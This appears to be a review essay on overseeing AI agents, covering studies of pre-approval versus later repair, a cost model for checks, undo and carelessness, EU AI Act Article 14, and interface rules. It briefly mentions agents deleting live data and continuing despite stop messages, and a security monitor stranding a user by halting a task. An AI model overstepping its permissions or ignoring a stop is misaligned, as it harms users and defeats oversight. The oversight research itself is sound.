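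The results don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers compared each form of control with no control, but did not compare the two directly. With about 52 students in each group, the gap between 69.2% and 58.5% could easily be due to chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.25). The experiment also can't rule out a substantial benefit from input control, because the measured increase of 14 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 33.

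The input control was also much weaker. Students could set it only once, before they saw any forecasts, by choosing one of four weights for market sentiment. According to their instructions, sentiment had only a moderate effect on the price, while the other three factors had a considerable effect. Students with output control could change every forecast after seeing it. The experiment therefore compared forms of control that differed in strength and frequency as well as timing.

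Cheng and Chouldechova tested a stronger kind of process control with participants from two online platforms. People relied on the model more when they could choose the algorithm that developers would train, but not when they could change its inputs. Combining process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than either did alone. The later version of the study, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control, and the team had trouble reproducing results. The benefit of adjustable forecasts may therefore depend on who takes part, although a later replication by Bohlen and colleagues found a clear benefit.

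Process control resembles input steering, and outcome control resembles output review, but neither matches what an agent's user does. Choosing a training method is very different from telling an agent which emails to keep. Participants also adjusted the forecasts before the forecasts counted towards anyone's pay, which resembles editing a draft. None of these experiments tested whether people could undo something after it had taken effect.

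The experiments also tested whether people would accept the model, not whether relying on it was safe. They used tasks in which the model usually beat people, so using it more was nearly always the right decision. A bad forecast cost the participant a little money and affected nobody else. A user may be wrong to hand more work to an agent that can delete a mailbox, and a single serious error can outweigh many small successes. A two-percentile adjustment that makes people comfortable with a good forecasting model could make them just as comfortable with a dangerous agent.

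### Editing the plan or supervising the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether control improves an agent's work by varying when people could intervene. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan by changing, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Some could supervise the execution by approving each action, commenting on it or specifying a different one before the agent took it, and by having the agent repeat a step if they disliked the result.

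The team randomly assigned 248 people to one of four groups: no involvement, planning only, execution only, or both. Everyone worked on the same six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. The table shows how often each group got the right result.

| Task | Initial plan (out of 5) | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
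|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change an alarm | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but there were clear effects in some individual tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless somebody split the step. Participants could fix this only during planning, because they couldn't go back to the plan once execution had begun. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which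 people could correct only during execution.

Involvement also did harm when the original plan was perfect, because editing made the plan worse on average in all three tasks. The alarm plan's score fell from 5 to 4.3 in the group that could only edit plans, and the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, so they may have removed details that the agent needed, though He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

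Involving people in planning and execution brought no significant overall benefit in judging whether to trust the agent at either stage. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated when a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. For the three tasks that began with flawed plans, trust was calibrated in 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

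Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised execution reported more effort. Participants were also less confident about the stages they took part in. The group with no involvement was the most confident, although only 54% of its results were correct.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but the evidence is modest. Among people who hadn't edited the plan, the average was almost the same with supervision of the execution (53%) as without it (54%). Among people who had edited it, supervision raised the average from 47% to 56%, perhaps partly by repairing damage from their own edits. A separate analysis of execution excluded cases where editing had made the plan worse, which left groups that were no longer strictly comparable. Even then, supervision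 significantly improved only the Japan task.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the paper came out. Even with a top-rated plan, it produced a wrong result about a third of the time, usually because it got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so supervisors would have less to correct, but the risk that a user spoils a good plan may not have fallen as much. Developers sometimes check a plan closely and the later work only lightly, a shortcut that could miss errors like these because they occurred even when the plan was perfect.

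### Feeling in control without doing better

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three ways of working with an AI data analyst:

- In the conversational version, the AI did the whole analysis, and the user could ask for changes afterwards.
- In the stepwise version, it worked on one step at a time and showed its assumptions and code for each, which the user could edit before going on.
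- In the phased version, the user could edit the assumptions for the whole task, then the plan, then the code.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data used all three versions, with two tasks for each. The team altered the data so that the AI could not succeed alone. In one task, for example, participants had to find the top-rated products by Nivea, but the data listed Nivea under several sub-brands. When a participant wrongly thought they had finished, a researcher pointed out the remaining problem.

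Participants felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phased versions and found it easier to intervene when the AI went wrong, but their results were no better.

| Measure | Conversational | Stepwise | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed about remaining errors | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time per completed task | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

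The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and too few tasks went unfinished for a useful comparison. But the study was small, and the researcher's hints helped nearly everyone finish, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants needed the fewest hints with the stepwise version, and hint counts are the best available sign of who overlooked mistakes. A larger study without hints might have found that editing each step helps people catch errors.

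In interviews, participants described a drawback of early control that isn't in the table. When they changed an early assumption, the AI regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits. Some therefore avoided early changes, even when that was the natural place to fix a problem. One participant complained of having to reread everything after each small change. Others preferred conversation because they could predict how the AI would respond to a prompt, but not to an edited assumption.

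Early control may also prompt people to check assumptions they would otherwise accept, though this benefit is hard to measure and the evidence for it is one participant's account. The participant looked more critically at assumptions they could edit, and said that with fixed ones they would "just go with it".

Dietvorst and colleagues had found a sharper conflict between satisfaction and results in their last experiment. They made 818 people use the model for ten forecasts. Some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and others could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or without limit. The people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, but those who could do so without limit made significantly larger errors than those who couldn't change anything. After everyone learned how well they had done, only the group that couldn't change anything became significantly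 less satisfied, even though its forecasts were the most accurate on average.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In the last study, participants used a new review screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

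*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked an agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they observably do, such as reading code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a defect. To measure all three, the researchers tracked participants' eyes during six programming tasks with an agent, and some of the tasks contained a planted defect. By these definitions, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants gained perceived oversight, but their study could not establish whether they gained effective oversight.

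### Intervening live or diagnosing a failure afterwards

The most direct comparison of earlier and later control over agents uses AI models as supervisors. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. They collected 62 runs in which agents reliably failed, then gave other models one chance to fix each run.

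In the later form of control, called an autopsy, a model reads the entire run and learns that the run failed. It chooses one step and one replacement action for that step. The software returns the shop to its exact state before the step and performs the replacement, and the original agent continues by itself.

In live oversight, the supervisor follows the run and, before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. The supervisor can intervene only once and doesn't know whether the run will fail. Canale and Soulis mixed in 25 successful runs to count false alarms.

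An agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help, so the software also repeats the original action and lets the agent continue from there. It tries each version five times. The score is:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one run, for example, the agent failed to send a customer the required information. Seven models proposed a better email. With each of their emails, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five when it repeated its own email, so each model scored 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, but would have succeeded in three of five attempts from that point without the change, so this model scored −60.

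Four models took both roles on the same 62 failures. The table shows their average scores in percentage points.

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live intervention | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to 7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 3.2 (−8 to 14) |

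Only GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly worse at live intervention. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake after reading it. In 40% of the runs, the model intervened before the step it later named in its own diagnosis. In 90% of its diagnoses, the model named a step at which it could also have acted live, so lack of opportunity doesn't explain the gap.

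The two roles differed in information as well as timing. A model doing an autopsy had information about how the run ended, including that it had failed, while a live supervisor had to work out whether anything was wrong. This is realistic, since people usually know more afterwards, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of acting earlier from the effect of having less information.

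The simulation also made late correction unusually easy. The software could return the shop to any earlier moment, as if the agent had never issued a refund or sent an email. A real shop would have to ask customers to return the money. Equal scores in the two roles therefore don't mean the two forms of control would be equally useful, because a live supervisor can stop a bad refund without a rollback.

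The experiment provides little evidence about how people would do. Runs averaged 17 irreversible actions, and a person may tire of the questions, whereas a model can examine the seventeenth action as closely as the first. People may also intervene at different moments. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models watched a student work through problems such as brain teasers and could step in to help. People intervened less often and much later, on average about three-quarters of the way through, compared with about a quarter for the models. A human supervisor might avoid GPT-6.1 Sol's early interventions but miss the last chance to stop a refund.

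Acting too early can also do harm in other settings. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with different amounts of human participation, included 13 tasks that agents completed with less participation but failed with more. A language model attributed 7 of these failures to intervening too soon, 6 to redundant or distracting input, and none to misleading input. Agents also sometimes correct their own errors. *ReplayRCA* largely excludes such cases because it uses only reliable failures. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines how to predict whether an agent will recover, so that a supervisor can leave it alone if so.

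*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent live as it used websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent. But they often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through all the terms and conditions. Supervision that succeeds at avoiding dark patterns could therefore look poor if it is measured by completed tasks. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

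### Why the results conflict

In several of these experiments, people felt more satisfied, more confident or more in control without getting better results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, results improved when people could see a particular mistake and fix it, as with the missing currency exchange. Results got worse when people changed something that was already right, as with the alarm.

A simple calculation shows how the same involvement can help one agent and harm another. Let *a* be the share of tasks that the agent gets right alone, *f* the chance that the user fixes a wrong result, and *b* the chance that the user spoils a right one. The change in the success rate is:

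*f* × (1 − *a*) − *b* × *a*

Suppose users fix 20% of wrong results and spoil 5% of right ones. Their involvement raises the success rate by 7.5 percentage points if the agent is right half the time, but lowers it by almost 4 points if the agent is right 95% of the time. The gains and losses cancel out when the agent is right 80% of the time. These values of *f* and *b* are invented, but they illustrate why an experiment with GPT-3.5 can't settle how much people should intervene with a current agent. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, whereas a user who prevents one disastrous payment may do more good than harm even after spoiling several alarms.

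The strength of the control explains some of the disagreement about inputs. Choosing the training method had a clear effect on people's willingness to use an algorithm, but changing one minor weight did not. Other researchers found that people rely on an algorithm more when it uses their own forecasts as an input or lets them select its variables. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no benefit from changing inputs, so strength can't be the whole explanation. People may also need to understand what their choice will do.

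Control made people more satisfied in forecasting but less confident in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study because the tasks were different. Adjusting a forecast is quick and doesn't require looking for a hidden flaw. Editing a plan means learning what the agent can do and working out how it will interpret each step. Data analysts felt more in control when they could edit individual steps, but they were experts who could read the code. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* came from the general public and had about half an hour for the whole study.

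The choice of measure matters just as much. Dietvorst and colleagues found that more people chose to use a model when they could make small adjustments to its forecasts. This improved accuracy mainly because the model was good and the adjustments were small. With a bad model, the same willingness to use it would have made people's forecasts worse.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people either to steer an agent beforehand or to repair its work afterwards, on the same tasks and with lasting consequences. *ReplayRCA* comes closest, but it used models instead of people and a perfect rollback. A fair test would have to vary the kind of help as well as its timing, because a well-timed intervention can still give the agent the wrong instruction. *When to Intervene?* lists the combined effect of timing and method as a topic for further experiments.

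## Choosing between a check beforehand and a repair afterwards

The model below compares the losses from checking an action beforehand with those from checking it afterwards. It can't replace the missing experiment, and all its numbers are made up, but it can show what the choice between earlier and later control depends on. Horvitz's rule for when to ask, by contrast, compares the options for one uncertain decision.

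### A small cost model

Suppose the agent sorts the inbox in batches and occasionally bins a few receipts along with the newsletters. If nobody notices, the user later has to ask shops for copies. The model measures everything in minutes of the user's time:

- *p* is the chance that a batch contains such an error.
- *L* is the loss if the error stands.
- *a* and *r* are the effort of checking before and after the action.
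- *b* and *d* are the shares of errors that the earlier and later checks catch.
- *u* is the cost of reversing the action.
- *h* is the harm that remains after the reversal.

An error caught beforehand costs nothing beyond the check itself. The average costs per batch are:

No check: *pL*

Check before: *a* + *p*(1 − *b*)*L*

Check after: *r* + *p*[*d*(*u* + *h*) + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Both: *a* + *r* + *p*(1 − *b*)[*d*(*u* + *h*) + (1 − *d*)*L*]

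Suppose 2% of batches contain an error (*p* = 0.02), an uncorrected error loses the user 200 minutes, and each check takes half a minute. The earlier check catches half of the errors and the later one 90%, because receipts are easier to spot in a list of what the agent binned than in its plan. If the messages are still in the bin, recovering them takes two minutes, so *u* + *h* = 2. If the agent has emptied the bin, the user still has to write to the shops, so *u* + *h* = 200.

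| Minutes per batch | Messages still in the bin | Bin emptied |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Check before | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Check after | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| Both | 1.22 | 3.0 |

The 0.94, for example, is 0.5 + 0.02 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200). When an action is quick to reverse, reviewing it afterwards is the best choice, and adding an earlier check takes more time than it saves. Once the bin is empty, a later review is worse than no check at all, because it takes half a minute and can't recover anything.

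With the other values unchanged, a later check alone is best when *u* + *h* is below about 33 minutes, an earlier check alone is best above about 144 minutes, and doing both is best in between. The formula for checking afterwards assumes that the user reverses every error they find, which can waste effort. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* gives the example of someone who accidentally nudges the volume of a music player and can just leave it.

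### What happens when the assumptions fail

Checking beforehand is only worthwhile if the user can see the error at that point. If the plan just says "delete old newsletters", they might catch one error in ten and lose 4.1 minutes per batch, slightly more than if they did nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* recommends a dry run, in which the agent simulates a plan and shows what would change before acting. If a dry run let the user catch 90% of errors, they would lose 0.90 minutes per batch, slightly less than with a review afterwards, even if the messages were still in the bin. But an agent can simulate a deletion much more reliably than it can predict a hotel's reply to an email.

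Someone also has to notice a visible error. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the early check caught errors at that rate, each batch would lose an average of 3.96 minutes, almost as much as with no check. The later check may also miss errors, and it is better than the early one only if it catches more than about half of them. The formulas also leave out the damage a check can do to good work, which He and colleagues saw when participants edited sound plans. If the early check wrongly stopped 3% of good batches, at 20 minutes each, it would add an average of 0.6 minutes per batch.

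The model also assigns the whole loss to the person who decides whether to check. Suppose the missing receipts belong to a shared account, and colleagues lose 198 of the 200 minutes. The user's own expected loss is then 0.04 minutes per batch, so a half-minute check looks like a waste of time to the user, although it would save the group far more time than it takes. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people, as in the waiting-list example.

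The figures for doing both assume that the two checks fail independently. In 10,000 batches, 200 contain an error, and two independent checks would let 10 of those through. If the later check missed only errors that the earlier one missed, 20 would get through, and the time needed when the messages are still in the bin would rise from 1.22 to 1.42 minutes.

That is the worst case only if the later check still catches 90% of all errors. An early approval may reduce that share, as it did for the developers who checked a plan closely and then checked the later work only lightly. If the later check catches less than about a quarter of the errors the first check missed, it isn't worth the half minute it takes.

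Checks tend to fail together when they share a person, a source of information or a credential. Lemkin's team wrongly believed its test data was separate from its live data, and the same belief would have misled them both before and after the deletion. At PocketOS, one key could delete both the database and its backups. A second check helps most when a different person does it using records the agent didn't write, and when the agent can't reach whatever the repair relies on.

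### The case for checking first

One reason to check actions beforehand is that some errors cause permanent losses, which an average can hide. Suppose that one error in a hundred permanently destroys 100,000 minutes of work, while the other 99 take two minutes each to reverse. With the same catch rates as before, the user loses an average of 12.5 minutes per batch when checking beforehand and 20.9 when checking afterwards. The rare permanent loss makes checking beforehand the better choice, although the user may never have experienced one.

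Designers can arguably make many otherwise permanent losses reversible. *Parallax (2026)*, a proposed security design for agents, requires the system to save enough of its earlier state before any destructive action to allow a rollback. On this view, nothing the system does within its own domain has to be irreversible. But the design can't guarantee the same for emails or calls to other companies' services, so it recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system. Permanent loss is therefore mainly a concern for actions that reach outsiders, and for local ones where nobody has saved a copy.

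Another premise is that people shouldn't have to bear a risk they never agreed to. This is a good reason to prevent harm to them, but the user's approval is a poor safeguard because the user can approve an action that harms someone else. The booking system could instead block an agent from changing any member's place except its own user's, even if the user approves the change.

People affected by an agent's actions also need a way to complain when prevention fails. *When Agents Act Unwatched (2026)* proposes giving each action an identifier, so that a person can challenge it without reconstructing everything the agent did. The organisation would state who reviews the challenge and what remedies exist. A customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent to get an error in their record corrected.

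Refusing an action may harm the user, even though early control seems attractive partly because refusal looks safe. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an invented example. A user lets an assistant pay a holding deposit on a flat and send the documents the application requires. After the assistant has paid, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly blocks the request and ends the task, and the user loses the flat and the deposit.

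A person in that position could have negotiated, or decided to hand over the data to save the money. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the trade-off before it gives up, so that the user can choose which loss to accept. Their proposal helps only if the user is available in time, and they acknowledge that the user may be asleep or offline. A limit that stops a task halfway can therefore cause losses that the simple model leaves out. Checking before the first payment would avoid some of these losses, but not those caused by a demand that nobody could foresee.

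### The case for repairing later

Most actions are harmless, so a reviewer who checks each one spends most of their time on good work. Defenders of late control often give this as a reason not to check in advance, but it also applies to checking afterwards. If the two checks take equally long, the chance of error doesn't affect which is better. In the example, checking afterwards is better whenever *u* + *h* is below about 89 minutes.

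Reviewing actions afterwards saves effort mainly because the user can review many at once. A ten-minute review of 100 actions takes six seconds per action and interrupts the user once. But the agent may repeat the same mistake 100 times before anyone looks. Approving a plan beforehand also covers many actions, so late control has this advantage over confirming each action but not over every form of early control.

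Patil and colleagues argue that results are easier to judge than instructions. This argument supports drafts and dry runs as much as undo, because a draft or dry run lets the user judge a result before it takes effect.

Relying on repair assumes, most importantly, that a repair will still be possible when the user wants it. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can make an action reversible after it happens, because reversal depends on what the action left intact. Someone must already have kept a copy, delayed the deletion or negotiated a refundable fare, for example. Whether a user can undo an action therefore depends partly on what a designer decided earlier.

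Bhatia and Neuman would build that decision into the permission. When an agent passes part of a task to another company's agent, the second agent doesn't receive the whole plan, so it may not know how to cancel what it has done. They propose that the digital token granting permission to incur a cost also carry the instructions and authority for the remedy, such as releasing a reserved sum. They haven't built the system, and they concede that no token can recover a deposit the user has forfeited.

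### Does the promise of undo make people careless?

Late control also relies on people staying reasonably careful when they know they can undo a mistake. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi argued in *Alas I am Undone* (1996) that undo encourages people to explore and take risks, which is fine as long as undo always works. In Microsoft Word 5.1, undo nearly always worked, but switching to or from the outline view disabled it. A user who had learned to rely on undo could therefore lose work that a more cautious user would have kept.

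Word 6 fixed that problem and let users undo up to 100 steps, which created a new risk. If someone went back too far and then touched the space bar before pressing "redo", the program discarded all the steps they could have restored. Dix and colleagues reasoned from examples and didn't measure how users behaved. They also accepted that an undo which works 99% of the time may be better overall than no undo.

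The model supports that concession. Suppose undo fails in 1% of attempts, and users stop checking beforehand altogether because they have it. Their average time lost still falls from 2.5 minutes without undo to 0.97 with it. The error rate would have to rise from 2% to about 8.5% before they were worse off. Some loss of care is sensible, since a mistake that takes two minutes to fix deserves less attention than one that takes 200. But people may become equally relaxed about actions the undo button doesn't cover.

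The closest experimental evidence comes from *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999), which reported three experiments on how the time or effort an action takes affects planning. In the first, people solved a puzzle by sliding and jumping pieces. When the researchers made only the undo command harder to use, people planned more and needed fewer moves. The second experiment found the same effect with a different puzzle, when the computer locked people out for a while after every move. The third found it in an office administration task.

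If people plan more when undoing a move is hard, they probably plan less when it is easy. But these participants were choosing their own moves in a puzzle, where a mistake only wastes time. Someone approving an agent's request is doing a different task, and might click "allow" just as quickly without an undo button.

Making people wait longer isn't always better. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) gave 20 people a planning problem and made 12 of them wait after each set of results before they could use the computer again. Those who waited five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access. An eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The groups were too small for the exact times to mean much.

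The evidence about agents is indirect. Most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. This could be a sensible response to a smaller risk, and the survey can't show whether they also read such requests less carefully. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same harmful requests with and without a promise that the actions could be undone, and including some requests that the undo didn't cover.

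Developers may be more prone to carelessness than users. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that when actions are easy to undo, developers will let an agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, because a product that asks fewer questions feels smoother. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when someone else bears the consequences. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis, and note that nobody has measured the effect in such systems and that researchers still debate it in road safety. They propose that each rollback permanently lower the agent's reputation score, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses that harmed nobody.

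*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about users, who may monitor their agents less if someone else runs and pays for a rollback service. It suggests making users pay an insurance premium or part of the cost of each rollback. That would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but it could discourage users from reporting a mistake while it is still easy to fix.

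### Combining the two

Most proposed designs use both kinds of control and vary the balance depending on the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends requiring more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair. It also recommends describing undo by its consequences, since restoring a file on the user's computer doesn't withdraw a version that the agent has already published. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* pairs dry runs with a log that has an "undo" button beside each reversible action. When an action can't be undone, the interface should make that clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email.

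When combining checks and repairs, a designer has to consider how bad the harm would be and who would suffer it, as well as whether the action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. For the Lisbon trip, the combination might look like this.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | No check | A record of the fares and the time of the search |
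| Move newsletters to the bin | No approval, but the software blocks permanent deletion | A list by sender, with a button to restore each group |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | A limit on the price | A reminder before the cancellation deadline |
| Pay for a non-refundable flight | Approval of the exact dates, airline and price | A receipt from the airline |
| Email a colleague about the trip | Review of the draft | A correction, if necessary |

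How many errors a check catches depends on the user's knowledge of the subject as well as their familiarity with the agent. Someone who can't read a shell command gains little from approving one, so a restricted folder and a saved copy would protect them better than another request for approval. A programmer may be able to judge the same command at a glance, but even an expert programmer may miss a visa requirement when booking travel for a colleague.

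In Anthropic's usage data, people moved from approving individual actions to interrupting Claude Code as they gained experience with it. A product could support this by starting new users with more drafts and narrower permissions, then letting them loosen the settings for tasks they know well. None of the studies tested this progression, and payments remain as hard to reverse for experienced users as for new ones.

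### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some combination of these controls for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Developers can build the measures in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system to carry out.

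Three of the requirements concern control over what the system does. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- decide not to use the system in a particular situation;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

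The article contains no general rule that a person must approve each action. The duty to make output reversible also does not clearly extend to the output's consequences. For example, a recruiter might reverse an AI system's rejection of a job applicant, but the post may already have gone to someone else. The words "safe state" matter for agents because a system that stops after paying a deposit but before completing the application may not leave the user safe.

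For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article does require a check beforehand. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This puts independent checks into law, although two people looking at the same poor image could still make the same mistake. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

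Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used in product safety and systems in eight listed areas, such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* explains. The article would probably cover an assistant that ranks job applicants but not one that only sorts newsletters and books trips.

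A general-purpose assistant can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions and marketing, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for, so a provider can't avoid the category by adding an approval button.

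None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Companies therefore still have little official detail on what an adequate stop or reversal function looks like.

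### Regulating the interface

Regulators could also require particular controls in an agent's interface. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 publicly available agent systems and identifies six interface patterns that a law could require. The paper focuses on the interface because a visible control needs a working function behind it, so a rule about the control can force changes deeper in the system. Rules on unsubscribing from marketing emails and on consent to data collection are precedents.

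| Pattern | What it gives the user | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A trace to follow live or read later | The stated reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Interruption and takeover | A way to stop the agent or do a step by hand | An action already in progress may finish anyway |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent records less | Being present doesn't guarantee paying attention |
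| Custom rules | Conditions under which the agent must ask | The agent may misread vague rules or nudge the user to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to correct what the agent has stored about the user | Developers can bury the option in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | Confirmation that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and whether the isolation still holds | A poor measure can make a broken sandbox look sound |

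Most of the six items on this list help before or during the work. The list doesn't include undo, and rollback comes up only as a problem to solve after a user takes over. A law based on this list alone could give users a good stop button but no way to restore what the agent had already deleted.

Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the patterns companies have the least commercial reason to offer. Many products already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox is still secure. By that standard, a dependable way to reverse actions in other companies' services might also deserve attention, because no single developer can arrange the cooperation it requires.

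They also recommend testing the effects on users and having evaluators verify that each control works as expected. This verification is essential, because a rule that required only a visible way to stop an agent might have accepted the chat window where Summer Yue typed her stop messages. A regulator could check a stop button by pressing it while an agent is deleting a large number of messages, then counting how many more it deletes. The analysis describes what existing products offer and doesn't test whether any of the patterns prevents harm.
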